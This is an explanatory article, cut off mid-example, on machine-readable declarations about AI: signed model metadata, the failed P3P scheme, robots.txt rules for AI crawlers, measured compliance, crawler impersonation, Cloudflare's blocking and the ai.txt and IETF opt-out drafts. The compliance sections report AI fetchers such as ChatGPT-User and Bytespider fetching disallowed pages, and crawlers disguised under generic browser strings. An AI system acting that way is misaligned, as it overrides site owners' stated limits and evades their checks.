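# Machine-readable declarations about AI systems and whether they can be trusted

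## What a machine-readable declaration is and what trusting one involves

A machine-readable declaration is a structured statement that an interested party publishes and that software can read without human help. Several kinds relate to artificial intelligence (AI). Website owners publish robots.txt files to ask crawlers (programs that fetch web pages in bulk) to keep away from certain pages. Developers attach model cards to the models they release, with fields such as the licence. Companies that run software agents publish agent cards listing what the agents can do, and makers of cameras and editing tools attach signed records of origin to images under the C2PA standard. The person or organisation that publishes a declaration is the declaring party, and whatever acts on it, such as a crawler, an agent, a platform or an auditor's script, is the consumer.

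The declaring party is "interested" in that it gains or loses from what the consumer does next. A developer wants people to download its model, and a photographer wants an AI company to leave the photographs alone. The phrase "without human help" separates a declaration from an ordinary document. System cards, the long reports in which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic describe a new system's abilities and risks, are mostly ordinary documents in this sense. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Blueprints of Trust* that people still write these cards by hand, and argue that developers should start moving the content into machine-readable form so that software can take over part of risk management. This would be faster, but nobody would be there to notice something odd. A program that only checks whether a test score is above 80 will accept a score of 140%, which a person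 would question.

### Facts and preferences

In a factual declaration, the declaring party asserts that something is true, such as that a model has a particular licence or that an image came from a particular camera. In a preference declaration, it asks others to do or not do something, as when a newspaper asks AI companies not to train on its articles.

A factual declaration can be false, and the consumer who relied on it usually bears the harm, so the consumer has to investigate the publisher. A declared preference is hard to call false, though someone can publish one for content they do not own. The usual problem is that a consumer ignores the preference, which harms its publisher. The publisher therefore has to monitor the consumers who read it, often without knowing who they are.

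Some declarations both state a fact and set rules for users. A licence field states that the developer has released the model on certain terms that set out what users may do with it. The statement can be false, for instance if the developer built on someone else's model and had no right to offer those terms. Users can also ignore the terms even when the statement is true.

### An invented example

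Suppose a developer, Fenwick Labs, puts the following file next to a translation model on a download site. The file is in JSON, a plain-text format for names and values that most programming languages can read.

```json
{
  "publisher": "fenwick.example",
  "model": "fenwick-translate",
  "version": "2.1",
  "licence": "apache-2.0",
  "evaluation": { "test": "news-translation", "score": 0.87 },
  "issued": "2026-03-02",
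  "signature": "MEUCIQDk...x7Q="
}
```

On 1 December 2026 a publishing firm's software finds the file while looking for a translation model. The firm has given it four rules: the licence must be on an approved list, the score must be at least 0.80, the declaration must be less than a year old, and the signature must be valid. The program first parses the text, splitting it at the braces, colons and commas and storing each value under its name. A missing quotation mark would make this step fail. The program then compares "apache-2.0", the label of a common open-source licence, character by character with the approved list and finds a match. It checks that the score, 0.87, is a number and is high enough. It subtracts the declaration's date from the current date and gets 274 days. Last, it checks the signature with Fenwick's public key, and since everything passes, it downloads the model. The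 checks take a fraction of a second, and they don't include translating a sentence or opening the licence.

Whoever wrote the program also had to decide how it handles a missing or unfamiliar value, and that choice can determine whether the declaration has any effect. If Fenwick had put "fenwick-open" in the licence field, a strict program would have refused the model, while a lenient one would have carried on.

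### The questions a consumer has to ask

The firm's four rules cover only part of what it would want to know. It would also want to confirm the file's authenticity, or whether Fenwick really published it, since anyone can type "fenwick.example" into a text editor. Another concern is integrity, which means that nobody has altered the file since it was published, for example by raising a score from 0.61 to 0.87.

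Binding is the link between the declaration and one particular file, model version or service. It is weak in the example because it relies only on a name and a version number, so a dishonest download site could place Fenwick's genuine declaration beside a tampered model. Freshness is whether the declaration still describes the thing as it is now. Fenwick may have changed the licence in June, or retrained the model and kept calling it 2.1. The firm can see from the date when Fenwick issued the declaration, which helps, but a newer one may exist that the firm has never seen.

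A declaration can pass all these checks and still mislead by what it leaves out. Fenwick reports one test, but it may have run nine others that went badly, and the file has no field for the languages in which the model fails. Even if everything in the file is true, a buyer who saw the whole record might choose differently, so completeness has to be assessed separately.

To check whether the claim is true, the firm could run the test itself, if Fenwick has published it, and see whether the model scores 0.87. This is a different kind of work from examining a file, and it takes much more resources. The check also depends on binding, because a firm that runs the test on the wrong model learns nothing about Fenwick's claim.

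If a declaration states a preference, the last question is whether people will comply with it, rather than whether it is true. Suppose Fenwick added a field asking people not to use the model for automated sales calls. A reader could still ask whether the request is authentic, intact, current and so on, but inspecting the file could not show whether anyone will comply, because that depends on what people do after reading it.

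### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Cryptography, the mathematics of securing information, can settle some of these questions very well. Its simplest tool is the hash, a string of fixed length computed from an input of any size, from a single word to a model of many gigabytes. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same string, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two inputs that share a string. Fenwick could repair the weak binding by adding the model file's hash to its declaration, so that the firm could compute the hash of the file it downloaded and compare the two. On its own, though, a hash protects better against accidents than against attackers, because someone who controls the download site can swap the model and write the new hash into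 the declaration.

A digital signature protects against that attacker. Fenwick generates two large, mathematically related numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. To sign the declaration, Fenwick's software computes a hash of everything except the signature field, which cannot cover itself, and combines that hash with the private key to produce the signature. The firm's software computes its own hash from the text it received and checks it against the signature using the public key. The check succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. One extra space in the JSON changes the hash, so both sides need to follow the same rule for writing the declaration out as bytes, or genuine declarations will fail the check.

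If an impostor can persuade the firm that the impostor's public key is Fenwick's, every later check will pass. The usual remedy is a certificate, which is a statement signed by an organisation called a certificate authority that a certain public key belongs to a certain name until a certain date. A certificate is itself a factual declaration, and trusting it depends on a list of accepted authorities that somebody chose and that comes with the firm's software. For an ordinary website certificate, the authority typically checks only that the applicant controls the domain name, so a fraudster who registers "fenwlck.example" can get a genuine certificate for it. A thief who steals Fenwick's private key can also sign as Fenwick until the authority revokes the certificate and consumers learn of it.

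*Digital Signatures*, a project page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists only two assurances that a signature gives: that the claimed signatory signed the information (authenticity) and that nobody has modified it since (integrity). Neither covers whether the information is accurate. Suppose Fenwick's engineers measured 0.61 and the marketing department typed 0.87. If Fenwick signs the file and the certificate is in order, the firm's software will correctly report a valid signature. The same would happen after an honest typing error, or if Fenwick had trained the model on the test questions.

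The people who design signed formats acknowledge that a verifiable claim may be false. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, has a general format for signed claims called verifiable credentials. All but two of the documents that define it were web standards by May 2025, according to W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2025). W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024) states that verifiability "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein".

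A signature still has some indirect bearing on truth. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* describes how a recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence of who signed, so the signer cannot easily deny it later. A signed false score is better evidence against Fenwick than an unsigned one, and a company that knows this may take more care. But the deterrent works only if someone discovers the falsehood and someone has the power and will to act on it.

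Even the first two answers depend on certain mathematical problems staying hard to solve. A large enough quantum computer could solve the ones behind the older signature methods. AI has recently raised a second concern. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that on 2 December 2026 US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use, though with no "immediate and widespread threat". A day later NIST (2026) said it was confident in its newer, post-quantum standards and urged organisations to move to them faster. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out how signature methods are to change over, and a presidential order gives the most important US systems until 2031 to do it. Long-lived declarations are harder to protect, because once someone breaks a signature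 method, a forger can sign and backdate whatever they like, and an old genuine signature proves little unless an independent record shows that it existed before the break.

### P3P, an earlier attempt

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which W3C published in 2002, was an attempt to have web browsers act on machine-readable declarations. A website described its own privacy practices in a file, and the visitor's browser compared them with the visitor's preferences. A site could also send a short form, called a compact policy, along with a cookie, the small piece of data by which a site recognises a returning browser. The compact policy was a string of codes. TEL, for example, meant that the site used the data for telemarketing, and NID meant that it kept nothing that could identify the visitor. In *The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification*, Cranor, Dobbs and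 colleagues (2006) forbade false or misleading statements but admitted in the introduction that P3P had no technical means of making sites act on their policies.

By default, Microsoft's Internet Explorer rejected "third-party" cookies, those from companies other than the site on the screen, if they came without a compact policy or with codes that it classed as unsatisfactory. For *Token Attempt*, Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010) at Carnegie Mellon University collected compact policies from 33,139 websites in August 2010 and wrote software to check them for nonexistent codes, missing required codes and contradictory codes. They found at least one such error in 11,176 policies, or 34%. A few large hosts inflate this figure somewhat, and counting by domain lowers it to 24%. Only 21% of the sites had the full policy that the rules required alongside the compact one. Among 391 sites with compact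 policies that also held a certificate from the privacy company TRUSTe, the error rate was also 34%.

Some errors were slips, such as OPT for OTP. The team judged that most came from administrators who wanted Internet Explorer to stop blocking their cookies and did not consider whether the codes were accurate. Amazon's whole policy was the made-up code AMZN, and Facebook's in 2009 had been HONK. These policies worked because the browser checked only for objectionable combinations and skipped any code it did not recognise. It would have accepted 99% of the policies in the sample. Thousands of administrators had copied a string from the web. One faulty string, which appeared 2,756 times, came from Microsoft's support pages, which offered it as a fix for a problem with cookies.

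Another copied string ought to worry anyone who builds a validator, software that checks a declaration's structure and signature. It came from a post on the O'Reilly technical blog and turned up 4,360 times. It contained none of the errors that the team's software looked for, so the 34% leaves out the sites that used it. Leon and colleagues also compared the string by hand with the privacy policies of 30 of these sites. They could find no readable policy for 15 of them, and none of the policies at the other 15 properly matched the codes. If the other sites that used it were as careless as those 30, nearly half of all the compact policies in the sample were worthless.

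Google's cookies carried a policy that began "This is not a P3P policy!", which a person would understand, but Internet Explorer recognized no codes in it. Under P3P a site lists what it does, so an empty list means it does nothing. Microsoft's *Strict P3P Validation* (2013) explains that browsers following the standard therefore treated the sentence as a commitment not to track. When Microsoft complained in 2012, Google's head of communications replied, in Whetstone, *Google Responds To Microsoft Accusations About Bypassing IE Privacy Setting*, that P3P was a "self-declaration" protocol and that it was impractical to comply with it while offering modern web functions. This is partly fair, since the vocabulary dated from 2002, though the browser might also have blocked Google's cookies if the policy had been honest. Microsoft later added an option to reject policies with unknown codes, but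 users had to switch it on, and it would still have accepted the O'Reilly string, in which every code was valid.

In a 1999 passage that Microsoft quotes, Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor, wrote that a company that breaks its privacy promise has acted fraudulently, and that this was a legal matter that software could not solve. Regulators from several countries agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was legally binding. But Leon and colleagues noted that, by 2010, the US Federal Trade Commission had not brought any cases over deceptive machine-readable policies. Microsoft dropped P3P from its browsers in Windows 10, and W3C retired the specification in August 2018.

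## Robots.txt rules for AI crawlers and how often they are obeyed

Robots.txt is older than P3P and, unlike P3P, is still in use. Martijn Koster devised the format in 1994 so that website owners could ask crawlers to stay out of parts of their sites, and it remained an informal custom for almost thirty years. In 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published a specification for it, *RFC 9309*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues. A robots.txt file is a preference declaration. *RFC 9309* states that its rules "are not a form of access authorization", so the file does not block a crawler that ignores them.

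### How a crawler reads the file

A crawler that follows the standard first requests robots.txt from the top level of the host, for example gazette.example/robots.txt. A subdomain such as blog.gazette.example needs its own file. If the server returns an error code in the 400s, such as 404 for a missing file, the crawler may fetch anything. If the code is in the 500s, meaning the server has failed, the crawler must assume the whole site is off limits. A firewall that answers all of an unwelcome crawler's requests with code 403 ("forbidden") also blocks access to robots.txt, so the crawler may treat the site as having no rules.

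A robots.txt file consists of groups, each starting with one or more user-agent tokens (the names robots.txt uses for crawlers), followed by Allow and Disallow rules that specify the beginnings of paths. A crawler merges all the groups that list its token, or uses the group marked with an asterisk if none do. It then follows the longest rule that matches the page it wants. If an Allow rule and a Disallow rule tie, the Allow rule applies. If no rule matches, the crawler may fetch the page.

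Suppose a newspaper, the Gazette, publishes this file:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/free/
```

OpenAI has three bots that would each read this robots.txt file differently. GPTBot, which collects training data, should not fetch /news/flood.html, because the only matching rule is "Disallow: /", which covers every path that begins with a slash, and all paths do. Two rules match /press/logo.html, but GPTBot may fetch that page because "/press/" is seven characters long and takes precedence over "/", which is one.

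OAI-SearchBot gathers pages for ChatGPT's search answers. It may read /archive/free/1999.html, because the Allow rule (14 characters) is longer than the Disallow rule (nine), but it should not read the rest of the archive. It may also read everything under /drafts/, which the Gazette surely didn't intend. Once a group names a crawler, the asterisk group no longer applies to it, so the Gazette needed to repeat the drafts rule in OAI-SearchBot's group.

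ChatGPT-User fetches a page when someone using ChatGPT asks about it. The file has no group for this crawler, so the asterisk group applies, and the crawler may open anything outside /drafts/, including the paid archive.

Mistakes in robots.txt can give AI crawlers access that the site owner meant to deny. *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance* (Cui, Zha and colleagues, CCS 2025) examined 582,281 robots.txt files collected from popular domains in April 2024 and found 42,930 that named at least one of 18 crawlers linked to large language models. Of these, 74 used "Disallow: *" where the standard requires "Disallow: /". A common parser treats the faulty line as permission to fetch everything, and weather.com had used it for GPTBot. Mashable had pasted its AI rules into the middle of its rules for all crawlers, so the rest of that group, including an Allow rule, applied to Google-Extended instead.

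### Fetching a page at a user's request

The Gazette could add a group for ChatGPT-User, but it might not help. The trade news site PPC Land reported that in December 2025 OpenAI removed from its documentation the statement that this fetcher complies with robots.txt, reasoning that a fetch started by a user is not automated crawling. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*, described new data in August showing that the fetcher was reaching sites that had disallowed it. Perplexity also exempts its user fetcher, and according to the website No Hacks, Google's ignores the file too. Anthropic, however, committed all three of its bots, including Claude-User, to obeying robots.txt in February 2026.

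OpenAI has a reasonable case for ignoring robots.txt when an assistant opens a page for a user, since a web browser doesn't check the file when a person clicks a link to the same page. Publishers can answer that nobody sees the advertisements when software reads a page, and that an assistant may open a dozen pages to answer one question. RFC 9309 covers "automatic clients", and it is arguable whether that includes a program acting on a person's request.

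### Tokens that name a use

Google-Extended is a policy token that appears in the Gazette's file where a crawler's name would go, though Google has no crawler of that name. Googlebot fetches pages for Google Search, and Google can use the same copies to train its AI models. Google checks the Google-Extended rule to decide whether its generative models may use the pages, but the rule does not affect Googlebot's fetching. Apple's Applebot-Extended works in the same way.

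A site can use a rule for Google-Extended to refuse training and still appear in search results, which a rule against Googlebot would not allow. But the site cannot check whether Google obeys the rule, because its server records would look the same either way. If GPTBot ignores a rule, by contrast, its visit appears in the records.

### How many sites write AI rules

Site owners reacted quickly when OpenAI documented GPTBot in August 2023. In *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, Calvano (2025) counted almost 125,000 sites with rules for GPTBot that month and 578,000 by November.

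Estimates for 2026 vary by type of site. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), a survey of 11,100 sites by a company that sells scraping tools, found that 12.7% disallowed AI crawlers by name. Another 27.2% disallowed all bots, which includes AI crawlers whether or not the owners had them in mind. SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026) cites a Cloudflare scan of 4,261 robots.txt files on 5 October, which found that 546 (13%) disallowed GPTBot.

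News sites are much stricter. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) found that the share of reputable news sites disallowing at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. The share was 9.1% among sites that a media-rating organisation classed as sources of misinformation, so a crawler that obeys robots.txt will collect a larger proportion of misinformation than one that ignores it. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, by the news industry's standards body IPTC, reports that 41.3% of the sites IPTC crawled in 2026 blocked CCBot, the crawler of the non-profit archive Common Crawl. Some publishers now disallow bots by default instead of listing AI crawlers one at a time. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) reported in November that the newspaper had made this change.

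Few young software companies block AI crawlers. In *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) read the robots.txt files of 569 start-ups on 7 October 2026. They found that 18 blocked a training crawler, three blocked an AI search crawler, and 467 mentioned no AI crawler.

A robots.txt file can also fail to reflect its owner's wishes. Cui and colleagues found 98 sites whose terms of service forbid AI training. Of these, 43 completely disallowed GPTBot, and 18 gave full access to all 13 training-related crawlers the team checked. Another 1,583 domains, including the academic publisher Elsevier's, disallowed GPTBot entirely but gave full access to CCBot, which collects pages for Common Crawl's archive, even though many developers train on that archive.

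### Experiments on compliance

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment at Duke University in which staff replaced the robots.txt file on one busy site every two weeks. The first version, the site's ordinary file, disallowed only three paths. The second specified a 30-second wait between requests for every bot, using Crawl-delay, a directive that many sites include although it is not part of RFC 9309. The third limited most bots to a single directory, and the fourth disallowed the whole site. Eight bots, mostly search crawlers such as Googlebot, were exempt from the last two versions.

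The team measured the share of each bot's requests that obeyed the rule, and compared it with the same bot's behaviour under the ordinary file. The total ban allowed bots to request only robots.txt itself. The averages below give more weight to busier bots. "SEO crawlers" belong to companies that help sites rank higher in search results. "Headless browsers" are browsers that run without a window, often for scraping.

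| Type of bot | 30-second delay | One directory only | Total ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI data scrapers | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| SEO crawlers | 65% | 83% | 64% |
| Headless browsers | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| All bots, including other types | 62% | 31% | 26% |

Kim and colleagues concluded from the bottom row that bots comply less as the rules grow stricter. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a slow crawler can meet the 30-second delay rule even if it ignores robots.txt, and the team counted a bot that visited only once as compliant. ClaudeBot, Anthropic's training crawler, scored 48% on the delay, which was not significantly different from its score before the rule was introduced.

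The pattern also fails for the crawlers that collect training data, which complied best under the total ban. Under that ban, GPTBot and ClaudeBot both scored 100%, while Bytespider, whose owner ByteDance makes no promise to obey robots.txt, scored 3%. Applebot scored 4%, although Apple does promise to obey it. The operator seems to matter more than the type of bot. In a smaller test by Liu, Luo and colleagues, which Kim and colleagues summarise, seven AI crawlers visited the site. The six whose operators had promised to comply all did so, but Bytespider again did not.

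Cui and colleagues tested ChatGPT-User in March 2025, when OpenAI's documentation still stated that it followed robots.txt. They set up a web server, disallowed one directory and asked ChatGPT to summarise a page inside it. According to the server's log, ChatGPT-User requested robots.txt and then, within the same second, the forbidden page. This fits the odd top row of the Duke table, from the same season, in which AI assistants mostly ignored a partial ban but fully respected a total one. ChatGPT-User is the only AI assistant that the Duke paper lists individually. Perhaps it recognised only total bans at the time, but neither team tested that.

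The same researchers asked ChatGPT about live prices and rankings on five sites that disallowed its fetcher. It answered 36% to 60% of the questions correctly, depending on the site. They treat this as evidence that it accessed the sites, but this evidence is weaker than the log because ChatGPT could have found some of the figures in a search index or on another site.

The third test looked for traces of disallowed text inside the models. Each model received a sentence from an article on a site that disallowed AI crawlers and had to produce the next sentence. Out of 1,796 sentences, Gemini 1.0 Pro produced a close match for 112, Claude 3 Haiku for 95 and GPT-4o-mini for 65. One of Claude's answers included a stray formatting tag from the original page, so some of this text had clearly been in the training data.

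The test has limits as evidence of disobedience. The prompt for these commercial models listed words from the correct answer that the model had to use, which makes a close match easier to get. A bigger problem is that all 1,796 sentences came from before 10 May 2023, and OpenAI did not announce GPTBot until that August, so a crawler could have collected them before the sites had any rule against it. Cui and colleagues note that developers might also have obtained the text through licensing deals or from companies that resell web data.

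### What server logs can show

For each request, a server log records the time, the network address it came from, the page requested, the server's response and the user-agent string, the text in which the visitor identifies itself. The log can show that a visitor identifying itself as GPTBot requested and received a disallowed page, but not whether OpenAI then trained a model on the page, added it to a search index or discarded it.

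The log also doesn't record copies that developers get elsewhere. FineWeb, a popular public training dataset built from Common Crawl's archive, contains 197,151 pages from sites whose terms forbid AI training, according to Cui and colleagues. A developer that downloads FineWeb never visits those sites. A log that shows no violations is therefore weak evidence that a publisher's articles have stayed out of training. The facts needed to settle the question are in the developer's own records.

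### Checking a crawler's identity

The user-agent string is an unsigned factual declaration that a crawler makes to a site. IETF's *REP* (2022), a draft of the robots.txt standard, gives the example "Mozilla/5.0 (compatible; ExampleBot/0.1; ...)". Anyone can send the same text by changing one setting in a scraping program. An impostor might pose as Googlebot, since few sites are willing to block it, or as an ordinary browser, to avoid looking like a crawler. In 2025 Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites, removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots after documenting undeclared crawlers that used a generic browser's string.

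Kim and colleagues looked for impostors by checking which networks each bot's requests came from. If at least 90% came from one network, they treated the rest as suspicious. They found suspicious requests for 18 bots, but only in small numbers, such as 33 of Googlebot's 9,103 visits and 381 of the 15,132 by Baiduspider, the crawler of the Chinese search engine Baidu. The university already filtered out some impostors, so other sites may see more.

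Many operators publish the IP address ranges their crawlers use. Petrosyan (2026), in *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents (Nov 2026)*, collects the official ranges alongside the user-agent strings. A site can compare a visitor's address with the ranges for the crawler named in its user-agent string. The address is harder to fake than the string because the server sends the page to the address on the request, so an impostor using Google's address would never receive it. However, the ranges change, and a site with an old list will turn away genuine crawlers. Cloudflare's *Building a better internet with responsible AI bot principles* describes checks of names and addresses as flawed but "better than nothing" until more operators adopt cryptographic checks.

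Web Bot Auth, a scheme under development at the IETF, uses digital signatures to let a site check who sent a request. The crawler's operator publishes its public key at a standard location on its own domain, and the crawler's signature on each request covers the name of the site it is visiting and an expiry time. A signature copied from another site's traffic fails because it contains the wrong site name. The signature doesn't show what the sender will do with the page, and an unsigned request could still come from a person or from a scraper that hides its identity.

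### Old names, cached files and earlier copies

A robots.txt rule can also fail to cover a crawler because the name it uses is out of date. Before Anthropic documented ClaudeBot in April 2024, many site owners had written rules for "anthropic-ai", a name that outside lists attributed to the company. Cui and colleagues found 2,746 mentions of "anthropic-ai" and 66 of ClaudeBot in the files they examined from that month. A file that names only "anthropic-ai" doesn't address ClaudeBot. The sites in their sample that later added the new name took a median of 80 days to do so. The researchers also recorded a visit from Google's Deep Research tool under the name "Google", which Google had not documented as a token.

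Crawlers keep copies of robots.txt so that they don't have to request it before every page. Search Engine World's *Pop quiz hotshot* explains that the standard advises them not to rely on a copy for more than 24 hours unless the file is unreachable. But on three Duke sites, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers consistently re-read the file at least once a week. During the total ban, 15 of 47 bots never requested it at all.

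Robots.txt rules apply only to future visits. A crawler that reads a new rule immediately may already have the content, and robots.txt has no directive for requesting that the operator delete it.

A crawler can obey robots.txt while rarely requesting it. One that reads the file once a day and then fetches 10,000 permitted pages complies perfectly, though robots.txt makes up just 0.01% of its requests. In November 2026, *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported data from ScalePost, a firm that tracks AI traffic, on more than 50 publisher properties. Crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had made about 1 billion requests in 30 days, of which 0.15% were for robots.txt. That percentage does not show whether the crawlers obeyed the file.

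Of 1 billion requests, 0.15% is 1.5 million. Spread evenly over 50 properties and 30 days, that would be about 1,000 a day for each property, whereas the standard's 24-hour limit calls for roughly one a day from each crawler on each host. Some crawlers might still never request robots.txt. To find them, ScalePost would have to break the figure down by crawler, and to find disobedience it would have to count requests for disallowed pages. TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, has published such a measurement, and found that 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed addresses, PPC Land reported in August 2026.

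### Blocking by network operators

Robots.txt is only a request, but a site can also refuse to serve a page to a crawler. Many sites use Cloudflare for this. Its servers sit between a website and its visitors and, according to PPC Land, handle more than 20% of the web. Cloudflare inspects each request and can reject it with a 403 error before it reaches the site. According to the SEOmator report, which uses Cloudflare's data, 23.8% of crawler requests received a 403 error in September 2026.

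PPC Land cites research from Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School in which news publishers that disallowed AI crawlers in robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. Sites lose the most by blocking a crawler used for both AI and search, such as Googlebot, because they also give up their place in search results.

Cloudflare changed its approach to these mixed crawlers several times in 2026. In July it replaced its single switch for AI bots with separate controls for search, training and agents acting for users, as The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls* reported. It also announced that from 15 September it would block training and agent bots by default on pages with ads. Under its plans, sites that refused training would also have blocked Googlebot.

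In August Lee, in *Say it once*, a Cloudflare blog post, set out four conditions on which a mixed crawler could avoid the block:

- It has to respect a no-training preference in robots.txt.
- Its operator has to let sites opt out of AI summaries.
- The operator has to report which pages it made available for training, along with figures on search results.
- The operator has to show publicly that refusing training does not hurt a site's place in ordinary search.

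PPC Land noted that no major operator offered the page-by-page report at the time. Even if one did, the site owner would be relying on another factual declaration from the company they were trying to check.

Lee's post also introduced a tool that writes a customer's Cloudflare settings into the customer's robots.txt file and updates the list of crawlers as new ones appear. Lee explained that some crawlers use a mismatch between the file and the actual blocking as an excuse to ignore the file. The tool should also help with outdated crawler names, at least for customers who leave it on.

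On 15 September, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced an "Accountable" designation and a shared approach with Apple, Google and Microsoft. *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (Southern, 2026) reports that customers who disallow AI training now stay open for search to crawlers that serve both purposes. According to *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026), 17% of Cloudflare's sites block training, and their blocks now become a robots.txt rule. Google and Apple already honour training opt-outs, and Microsoft plans to honour the rule for Bing from early 2027. Cloudflare can still block a crawler that only collects training data, but a site that wants to stay in Google's search results has to let Googlebot in and trust Google to keep its pages out of training.

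## Ai.txt and the competing signals for refusing AI training

Southern (2026), in *Google's Illyes*, reported in October that Google describes robots.txt as covering only crawling, not how companies use content afterwards. Google-Extended addresses later use, but only at Google. Since 2023, companies, engineers and researchers have proposed many signals that any AI developer could read. IPTC now checks news sites for eight opt-out mechanisms.

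### Three proposals called ai.txt

Spawning, a company that helps artists keep their work out of training data, released the first ai.txt in 2023. The file sits at the top level of a site, for example at gazette.example/ai.txt, and specifies which file types AI developers may use, such as all images ending in .jpg. According to Spawning's *ai.txt*, the file differs from robots.txt mainly in when software reads it. A crawler reads robots.txt when it visits a site, while a downloader is supposed to read ai.txt when it fetches an image or other media file.

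The timing matters because some image datasets, such as the public dataset LAION-5B with its billions of entries, contain only links to pictures. If an illustrator finds her pictures in LAION-5B and then writes a robots.txt rule, the links stay in the list, and anyone who trains on the dataset next year will download the pictures from her server. Software that checks ai.txt before each download would skip them if she had opted out there. This works even if the crawler found the link on someone else's site, because the software checks the site that hosts the picture.

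Ai.txt does not work for copies on other servers. An opt-out inside an image file could stay with the copy, and IPTC tracks a metadata field for this purpose, PLUS:DataMining. Plain text has no standard place for such a field.

Spawning passes ai.txt permissions to developers through its service, and it named Hugging Face and Stability AI as partners at the launch. It also offers people who train models a software package that checks opt-outs. A developer who uses neither has no particular reason to look for the file. Spawning's announcement doesn't include the number of sites that use ai.txt.

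*AI.TXT* (Cardillo, 2026) proposed a broader file in June 2026. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF and which lapses after six months unless renewed. Cardillo describes the format as a superset of Spawning's, but the file belongs at /.well-known/ai.txt, so software written for Spawning's address will miss it. A site can allow or deny training, scraping, indexing and caching, and set different rules for different paths or crawlers. It can also name a licence for training, link to a price list, ask for credit or request an audit record.

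The Training field defaults to "deny" if it is missing, while the other three permissions default to "allow". A file containing only the site's name and address therefore refuses AI training, which a person reading it would not guess. Cardillo requires the JSON version to state these defaults explicitly, which seems safer. The draft names no AI company that reads either version, and it expires on 14 December 2026.

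Li and colleagues proposed the third ai.txt in a 2025 paper, *ai.txt: A Domain-Specific Language for Guiding AI Interactions with the Internet*. Their rules can cover a single element of a page as well as a whole address, and can govern uses such as summarising. Site owners can also add instructions in ordinary English. The researchers built an editor for writing the files and tried two ways of applying the rules. In the first, a program converts them to XML, a structured text format, and enforces them in code. In the second, someone puts them in a language model's prompt and relies on the model to comply. The second is awkward because developers also train models to distrust instructions on web pages, where attackers may have hidden them.

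### The IETF's two drafts

The IETF's AI Preferences (AIPREF) working group has spent nearly two years on a common system. One of its two drafts defines what a site can ask for, and the other defines where to write the request.

In the first, Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, define three categories of use:

- **AI training** (train-ai) means using content to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model, which are the numbers that training adjusts.
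- **AI use** (ai-use) means giving content to a generative model as input when the user did not directly provide it, as when a chatbot looks up a page to answer a question.
- **Search** (search) means using content in an application whose main purpose is to direct people to it. The results have to link to the original and may show excerpts, but summaries fall outside the category.

For each category, the consumer assigns a value of "allowed", "disallowed" or "unknown". The value is "unknown" if the site states no preference, and the draft lets developers decide how to handle that case. The definitions permit more than a site owner may expect. Training a spam filter on a page is not "AI training", because a spam filter doesn't generate anything. If a site allows search but refuses AI training, a search engine can still train models on its pages, as long as it uses those models only for search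 as defined above.

Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, provide two places for the request. One is an HTTP header, a line of information that a server sends along with a page. The other is a new kind of line in robots.txt. The Gazette, the invented newspaper from the previous section, could write:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
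Content-Usage: /press/ train-ai=y
```

A crawler first checks the Allow and Disallow rules to see whether it may fetch a page, then looks for the longest matching Content-Usage path. It may fetch /news/flood.html but should not train on it. It may fetch and train on /press/logo.html. Pages under /drafts/ have no training preference, since no crawler should fetch them. As with other robots.txt rules, a changed preference applies only to later fetches.

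Small mistakes can cancel the request. The value has to be a lower-case y or n, so "train-ai=no" leaves the preference unknown. "Train-AI=n" does too, because capital letters in the label make the line unreadable. The site owner gets no warning of either error. As with fetching rules, the owner also has to repeat the lines in every group that names a crawler.

Neither draft is a standard yet. The group held a last call, the final round of comments before a draft moves on towards approval, but did not reach consensus. Alissa Cooper, a former chair of the IETF, reports in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026) that the participants have nearly settled the definition of AI training and, after more heated discussion, have provisionally agreed on most of the definition of search. They are still arguing about the remaining uses, which they have variously called "AI use", "inference"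 and "grounding".

That third category probably matters most to publishers' income. The post *aipref update* explains that many sites depend on advertisements shown to human visitors. The group revised its definitions after meeting in late August, but the September version of the vocabulary still opens with a warning that none of its contents reflect consensus. The two drafts expire in February and March 2027 unless the group renews them.

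### Cloudflare's Content Signals

Cloudflare put a similar scheme into use in 2025 without waiting for the group. Its Content Signals are also lines in robots.txt, for example:

```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-input=no, ai-train=no
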